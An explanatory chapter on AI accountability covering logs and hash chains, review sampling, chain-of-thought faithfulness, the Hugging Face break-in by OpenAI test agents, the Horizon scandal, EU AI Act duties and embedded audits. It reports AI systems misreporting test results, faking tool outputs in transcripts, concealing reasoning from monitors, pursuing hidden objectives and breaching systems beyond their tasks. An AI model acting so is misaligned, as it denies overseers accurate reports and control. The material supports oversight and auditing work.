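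When camps within a company disagree about what caused a fault, a log could show whether either is right. A log is a record that software writes as events happen. It gives the company traceability, the ability to reconstruct which system did what, on whose authority and with which inputs. Without a log, each camp will probably explain the fault by what it already believed.

### What to record

For the refund change, a useful log would contain these entries:

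| Field | Entry for the refund change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Round refunds to two decimal places" | What was the change supposed to do? |
| Model version | The vendor's release of 2 March | Is this the same agent that built up the good record? |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the company's standing instructions | Had anyone told the agent to skip something? |
| Inputs | The edited file, without the list of currencies it depends on | Could the agent have seen the fault? |
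| Tool calls | 212 tests started, 211 passed, the yen test timed out | What did the agent do? |
| Output | "All tests pass. No problems found." | What did the agent tell the engineer? |
| Permissions in force | Read code, run tests, comment | Could the agent have approved the change itself? |
| Human decision | The release engineer approved after 50 seconds without opening the test results | Who let the change through, and on what basis? |

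Both camps were partly right. The agent misreported its tests, and the engineer approved the change without checking them. The company had also never given the agent the list of currencies, which would have shown that the yen has no smaller unit. Without the tool calls in the log, everyone would have concluded that the company lacked a yen test, and someone would have wasted a day writing one.

The log has to record the exact model version, because a vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. It also has to record the agent's permissions at the time, since today's settings do not show what the agent could do three weeks ago.

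Companies often omit the last row. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly criticises firms that offer an organisational chart as proof of human control. It asks instead for a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, the triggers for intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. At the payments company, that record would include every override, with the engineer's reason for rejecting the agent's advice, so the company could later check which of them was right.

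A laboratory that uses its own model can trace a fault further back than the payments company, which would have to ask its vendor. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, recommends giving each dataset and training run an identifier so that a developer can trace a bad output to the data that may have caused it.

### Detecting alterations

Someone who looks bad in a log may be able to edit it. If the release engineer also administers the server that holds the log, she could change "50 seconds" to "15 minutes". A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. In a chain, the software computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous code:

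h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where e(i) is entry number i and h(i) is its code.

A toy version shows how this works. Let each entry be a number, and let H multiply the previous code by 7, add the entry and keep the last two digits, starting from a code of 0. Somebody then changes the second entry from 17 to 18:

| Entry number | Original entry | Stored code | Entry after tampering | Recomputed code |
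|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 17 | 81 | 18 | 82 |
| 3 | 80 | 47 | 80 | 54 |
| 4 | 33 | 62 | 33 | 11 |

Anyone who recomputes the codes will find that they stop matching at the second entry. Because this function is so simple, whoever made the edit could hide it by also changing the third entry from 80 to 73, which brings that entry's code back to 47. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, produces codes that are 256 binary digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that produces a given code.

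An administrator could instead recompute and replace every code from the second entry onwards, leaving no mismatch within the chain. Someone she does not control therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest code. If the security team saved 62 the evening before and now finds 11 in the same position, it knows that an earlier entry has changed. She can still rewrite anything added since the last copy undetected.

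The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent acts through a connection that the company does not log, no entry e(i) exists for that action, and every code will still match. The codes will also match if an entry was false when the software wrote it.

Comparing the log with a separate record of the same activity can expose such gaps. For example, if the live payment system received 412 changes in a week and the log holds 410 approvals, two changes went in without a logged approval. Accountants compare a company's books with its bank statement for the same reason.

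### Reading the log

Most entries in most logs are harmless, so finding the harmful ones is largely a matter of how people choose what to read. Suppose the company's customer service bot handles 100,000 sessions a month, and in 10 of them it gives one customer's details to another. If someone reads a random 1% of sessions, each harmful one has a 99% chance of escaping, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is

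1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

At six minutes a session, those 1,000 sessions take 100 hours to read. For a 95% chance of including a harmful session, the sample would have to cover about 26% of sessions, which would take one person roughly 2,600 hours, or a year and a half of work. If reviewers found no failures in 1,000 sessions, they could conclude by the rule of three only that the harmful share is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow 300 harmful sessions a month.

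The company can do better by deciding in advance where harm is likely. Suppose the bot opens a customer's account in 5,000 sessions, including eight of the 10 harmful ones. Reviewers could then read 800 of those 5,000 and 200 of the rest. They could also have a program read every session and flag suspicious ones. If it flags 80% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, people will have about 1,008 sessions to read.

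| Method | Sessions people read | Harmful sessions found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Risk-weighted sample | 1,000 | 1.3 | 75% |
| Automated review, then people | about 1,008 | 8 | nearly 100% |

The two better methods depend on a correct guess about what harm looks like. If all 10 harmful sessions were outside the 5,000, the risk-weighted sample would have only a 2% chance of catching any of them. The automated figure is valid only if the program's misses are unrelated. If all 10 leaks were of one kind that the program does not recognise, it would miss them all every month.

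Random sampling is poor at finding rare harm, but it doesn't rely on guessing which sessions are harmful. The company should spend most of its 100 hours on flagged and high-risk sessions and the rest on a random sample of the others. If that sample contains harmful sessions, the program or the risk categories need improvement.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can keep it, but that reasoning may omit something that influenced the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, reports an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint about the answer. When the hint had evidently changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

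The same problem could arise at the payments company if a developer attaches a note saying that a senior colleague has already checked a change, and the agent passes the change without mentioning the note in its reasoning. The omission is only weak evidence that the note had no effect. Suppose the security analyst thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the note had swayed the agent. If the agent mentions such an influence a quarter of the time, and never mentions one that had no effect, the omission lowers the probability only to about 43%. A mention of the note would have been much stronger evidence that it had swayed the agent. The analyst can learn more by rerunning the review without the note, several times because the agent's answers vary, and comparing the results. That requires the exact inputs, instructions and model version, which is another reason to log them.

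Training can make written reasoning less informative. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that they caught far more cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down. In 2026 Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether something similar explained why reasoning about oversight had almost vanished from one released model. If a company sees fewer worrying thoughts in its logs after an update, the agent has therefore not necessarily improved.

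Deployers often cannot see the full reasoning, because several vendors give customers only a summary. An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed that discarding the reasoning would still be a mistake.

### What records established about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

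The investigators had two main sets of records. One held more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. The other held about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also put the main events in order and trace assignments from one agent to another.

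The agents' written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. The agents had to retrieve a secret string from each piece of software they broke into, and many had received impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the strings. They continued because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a string improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using a grader that read transcripts. Someone with only a list of the agents' actions would have had little chance of discovering the mistaken belief behind them.

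The investigators also tested how complete their records were. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set containing every transcript that matched a search for the message board. They then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing partly because some agents' working environments had reset and wiped recent entries.

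Some of the entries that survived were false. The agents had researched how to fake their own records, and over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls with substituted results. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious experiments, but they note that better ones would have been harder to notice. A hash chain would not have exposed the fakes, because the software originally recorded the false results.

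OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had obtained administrator access to the servers behind it by 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages significantly, but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had been saving a chain of codes for the board somewhere the agents could not reach, the investigators might have been able to check whether the messages had been altered.

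Nobody could have read everything in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an attacking agent had been plainly deceptive, and a second then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They still judged that they could not have done the work in time without it.

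The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A log of the incident alone can't show this, so a developer also needs records that connect each model to its training.

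In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns against reading too much into an absence of evidence. Even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no large-scale copying of data, data may have left by a route that nobody logged. Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported limited access, and the company's reconstruction on 27 July added access to customers' content. The first notice was reasonable given what the company knew then.

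OpenAI also had some of the relevant records before the attack. On 26 June, agents were leaving one another messages in its internal software. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI started a security investigation. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased the messages, and the tests restarted the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's technical account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Logs are of little use unless someone with the power to stop a test reads them in time, and a repair can destroy evidence that nobody has copied.

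### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

OpenAI gave its investigators more records when they asked. The British Post Office instead withheld records about Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon was not AI, but the case shows how an organisation that controls the evidence can keep trusting a faulty system for years.

The Post Office introduced the Horizon software in 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters, who are self-employed and had to make up any money missing from their accounts. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing when it was not. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives. By 30 September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

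Each subpostmaster could see only her own branch's accounts, and many later recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The subpostmasters were in the same position as the four engineers who had each seen one rounding error, except that the organisation with the rest of the evidence did not want to combine it.

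The law made this worse. New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) explains that since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer works correctly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. Before then, prosecutors had to show that it had been working properly. A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the best evidence belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, and the Post Office was often also the prosecutor.

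A system's general reliability is little help to a court deciding whether one particular shortfall is real, although the presumption can sound reasonable because most computers are right most of the time. Suppose that in any month one branch in 5,000 has a real theft and one in 10,000 has a false shortfall caused by software. The software is then right about 99.99% of branches, yet a third of the shortfalls it reports are false.

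Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million on its court battle to stop subpostmasters proving that Horizon was to blame. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the independent firm investigating the complaints. During the litigation it resisted disclosing the error log. Once the claimants' experts could examine the log, they had the evidence that subpostmasters had lacked. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions.

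Sources disagree about how much blame the presumption deserves. DIGIT reports the British government's view that the injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was always questionable and needs urgent reform. The government is right that rules of evidence cannot prevent dishonesty, but the presumption and the failures to disclose reinforced each other. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, withholding the error log would have weakened its own case instead of the defendant's. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords still calling the presumption an absurdity in March 2026.

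The payments company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a developer says the agent never commented on her change, and a manager assumes it did, she will need records that only the manager or the vendor can retrieve. The company could avoid this by letting anyone involved in a disputed decision see the relevant log entries, and by including in the vendor's contract a requirement to hand over logs and lists of known faults.

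### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs of this kind for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as sorting job applications or assessing people's credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. The Act leaves the choice of fields mostly open, except for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the minimum log contents: the start and end of each use, the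 database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers, broadly the developers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers and the logs they control, unless other laws, such as data protection rules, provide otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records financial law already requires.

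These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

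*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two standards in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in June 2026, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the international standard as setting out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log based on risk, what deployers need to monitor a system, and what the instructions for use should contain. Both apply to AI systems in general, so a company with agents will probably have to decide for itself how to record delegation from one agent to another.

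The code-review agent is probably not high-risk, so the payments company may have no duty under these articles. Either way, it would be unwise to assume six months is long enough. The refund fault surfaced in three weeks, but some faults take longer, and subpostmasters were still contesting Horizon's figures many years later.

### Privacy, surveillance and cost

A complete log of the customer service bot contains customers' names, complaints and account details, which makes it worth stealing. The company can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive inputs in a separate store that few people can open, and deleting them sooner than the rest. Because removing an entry from a hash chain breaks it, the chain usually holds only a hash of the sensitive text, which is a code computed from it. The company can then delete the text and still verify the chain. The software should add a random string to the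 text before computing the hash, and delete the string along with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a short item such as a phone number by trying every possibility.

The log also records how staff work. The payments company now knows that the release engineer approved a change in 50 seconds, and a manager could use such records to rank engineers by speed or by how often they override the agent. These rankings can mislead, because an engineer who overrides the agent twice as often as her colleagues may work on code that it handles badly. If she learns that overrides count against her, she will make fewer of them, and the company will lose its evidence of where the agent is weak. She can also avoid being penalised for fast approvals by leaving the page open for 15 minutes, without reviewing the change any more carefully.

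Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before deploying a high-risk system at work. Annex III also includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a company that used its review agent to score engineers could bring it under the high-risk rules. A reasonable compromise is to record who approved what, restrict access to named entries to people investigating a specific fault, and use combined figures for everything else. Staff are more likely to accept this if the log also records managers' decisions about the agent.

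Storing logs is usually cheap compared with reading them. If each of the bot's 100,000 monthly sessions takes up two megabytes, six months of logs come to about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The investigators at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 in free credits for AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. Few companies could spend that on routine checks. A company can keep full records of the actions that matter most, such as those affecting money or card data, and shorter records of the rest, but it then won't be able to reconstruct some faults.

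Keeping logs also does not ensure that anyone can use them. IAPP observes that most medium-sized companies have a retention policy, but often cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the entries. The payments company can test whether its own logs are usable by picking a change from five months ago and asking an engineer who did not work on it to fill in all eight rows of the table.

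## Independent audit

An independent audit is an examination of a system, and of the organisation around it, by people who do not answer to those responsible for it. The payments company could ask for one because, although it now has good logs, everyone who might read them already has an opinion about the agent. The enthusiasts will expect the release engineer to blame the agent if she investigates the refund fault, and the sceptics will expect the product manager to clear it if he does.

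The company's internal audit department can do the audit if it reports to the board rather than to the head of engineering. Internal auditors can open any log without negotiating a contract, and they know how the company works. But the company pays their salaries, and a finding that embarrasses the chief executive could harm their careers. An outside firm has less to fear from one client's chief executive. However, the client chose the firm, pays its fee and can hire a different one next year. The firm also usually has only a few weeks and sees only what the client shows it.

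Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. METR once described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. In autumn 2026 both companies agreed written terms with outside evaluators.

### From the claim to the published report

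An audit starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "We use the agent responsibly" is too vague to test. "An engineer properly checks every change before approving it" is easier to test, and the payments company needs it to be true because its engineers are supposed to catch whatever the agent misses.

AI laboratories need checkable claims too. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues to build more advanced models:

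- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- If the model reasoned about doing so, the developer would detect it.

The scope sets the period, systems and teams the auditor will examine. At the payments company, it might cover all 300 changes from the past six months. The company could make its results look better by excluding the week before a big release, when people approve changes in a hurry. The auditor should therefore ask what the scope leaves out and why.

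Next, the auditor and the company agree on access. The auditor needs the logs, the test results and private interviews with engineers, who may say less if their manager is in the room.

The auditor then tests the claim that the engineers properly check every change. She searches the logs and finds that they approved 45 of the 300 changes without opening the test results. Someone can open a page without reading it, so she also submits 20 new changes containing faults of a kind the agent is known to miss, and arranges for a colleague to stop them before they reach the live system. The agent marks all 20 as clean, and the engineers catch 12. The 95% confidence interval for the engineers' catch rate on such faults is about 39% to 78%. This range is wide, but the results are enough to reject the claim.

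Tests of the agent itself are harder to design. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues add in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators have to examine everything an agent did, because it can take a shortcut and still produce a correct final result. Evaluating several of the agents on one security benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting engineers' time.

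A finding should separate what the auditor observed from what she concludes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a good example of a critical finding. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

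A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is weak. METR's finding gives Anthropic a reason to collect better evidence. If METR had found the conclusion false, Anthropic would have had a reason to change how it uses the model.

Before publication, the organisation can correct mistakes in the findings and reply to them. At the payments company, the head of engineering might object that five of the eight faults his engineers missed were trivial. If he is right, the auditor should say so but still report all eight. She should then publish the reply next to the finding, at least to the board and the staff of both camps, so that nobody hears only a manager's summary.

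Someone also has to check that the flaws an audit finds have been fixed. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

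Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The payments company can address this by agreeing in advance what it will do if a claim fails. For example, if the claim about human checking fails, it could hide the agent's comments until the engineer has written her own review.

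### A hospital checks its supplier's model

A deployer can audit a system without seeing inside it if it knows how the system's predictions turned out. The best-known example predates today's AI agents. Epic, which sells electronic health records software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's formula was proprietary, and few outsiders had tested it.

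Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63.

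At the alert threshold they examined, the results were:

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Stays with an alert and sepsis | 843 |
| Stays with sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

The model therefore missed two thirds of the cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already treated most of the patients it identified. Only 183 of the 843 cases involved a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have improved.

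Epic replied that the study had not included the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, which may explain some of the gap. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would not have known how far its own results fell short until it ran a similar check.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 with a different definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data, so the 2021 figures should not be used to judge the current version. In 2024, other researchers at Michigan showed how much timing affected the result for the original model. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected infection, the measure fell to 0.53. Much of the model's information seems to have come from doctors who already suspected sepsis. An auditor who counted scores from the whole hospital stay would have judged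 the model far more useful.

From 2025, US rules required developers of certified health records software to tell customers how they built and validated predictive tools, including any external validation. In December 2025 the government proposed removing much of that requirement.

The payments company could run the same kind of audit as the Michigan hospital. It knows which changes later caused trouble, so it can check the agent's old comments against them without the vendor's permission. The audit would give the company an error rate but wouldn't resolve the product manager's concern about hidden intentions.

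### What access reveals

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not admit to, then tested whether auditors could find that objective.

Developers often train a model by having another program, a reward model, score its answers. The researchers wrote documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, even where this made its answers worse. Further training taught it to conceal the goal.

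Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used tools that pick out concepts in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

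With only four teams, the result could be due to chance. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, it would have been the team with restricted access one time in four. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the successful teams used methods that the fourth team could not have tried. The teams also had clues that real auditors may lack. They knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited.

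Even full access to a finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A laboratory may use a model internally long before releasing it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

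Apollo Research cites METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) for the point that how a company supervises and restricts a model can often matter as much to the risk as the model's own characteristics. An auditor would need to know things that can't be learned by questioning the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place its models run and what staff do after an alert.

Because audits differ so much in depth, the word "audited" by itself tells a customer little. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to show how much confidence an audit can justify:

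| Level | What the audit involves |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor sees some non-public information but still takes much on the company's word. |
| AAL-2 | More access, a wider look at how the company governs itself, and less dependence on its own statements. |
| AAL-3 | Deeper and more continuous checking, intended to give high confidence in the company's claims. |
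| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. |

The AAL framework recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The higher levels depend partly on methods that do not exist yet. A customer should not treat an AAL-1 report as evidence that the developer was honest with the auditor.

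### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still have reasons to report favourable results. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission yearly audits of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, covering 473 plants. The researchers changed the audit system at 233 randomly selected plants, assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

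Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors had missed at least seven in eight of the plants over the limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

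A simple calculation suggests why the combination worked. Say that an auditor gains G from a false report, loses L if somebody exposes it, and faces a probability c of exposure. The false report pays only if

G > c × L.

When a plant can dismiss its auditor, the auditor's gain from a false report includes next year's fee. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally removes most of that incentive. Rechecking reports raises the chance of being caught. If rechecks cover one report in five and always expose a false one, an auditor comes out ahead by filing a false report only when the gain is more than a fifth of the loss from being caught. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

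The Gujarat result may apply only partly to AI. A second engineer can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about the same safety argument. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign among them, while only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models.

AI laboratories still choose their own evaluators, and some also pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture could still do careful work, but if its findings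 displeased Anthropic, it could lose their joint business as well as the audit fee.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by refusing payment. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its assessment there, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides a workspace. Refusing payment removes the fee from G, but G still includes the value of being invited back. Changing auditors on a schedule would reduce that value.

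### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open in them.

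Six METR employees now have Anthropic's hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

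Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The arrangement with METR is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication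 rights and an employee's level of access. The term "Anthropic's evaluators" may therefore refer to people with very different freedom to speak.

### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more of Apollo's conditions. Their terms compare with METR's at Anthropic as follows:

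| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception |
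| Access | Similar to an internal risk team's | Code, data and training results for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases |
| Control over people | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, and Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team |
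| Redactions | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo has an extra restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its explanation that it can publish such information only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the records or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If Apollo found no such gap and OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

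There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since an employee may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. But the rule works worst for things that left no record, and an auditor is most likely to learn about those only from a conversation.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, except that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore learn of a serious fault in an internal model that the public report has to leave out. Transluce can ask for more access during the audit, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

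METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and can examine saved versions of the model, records from training and tests, and monitoring data. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

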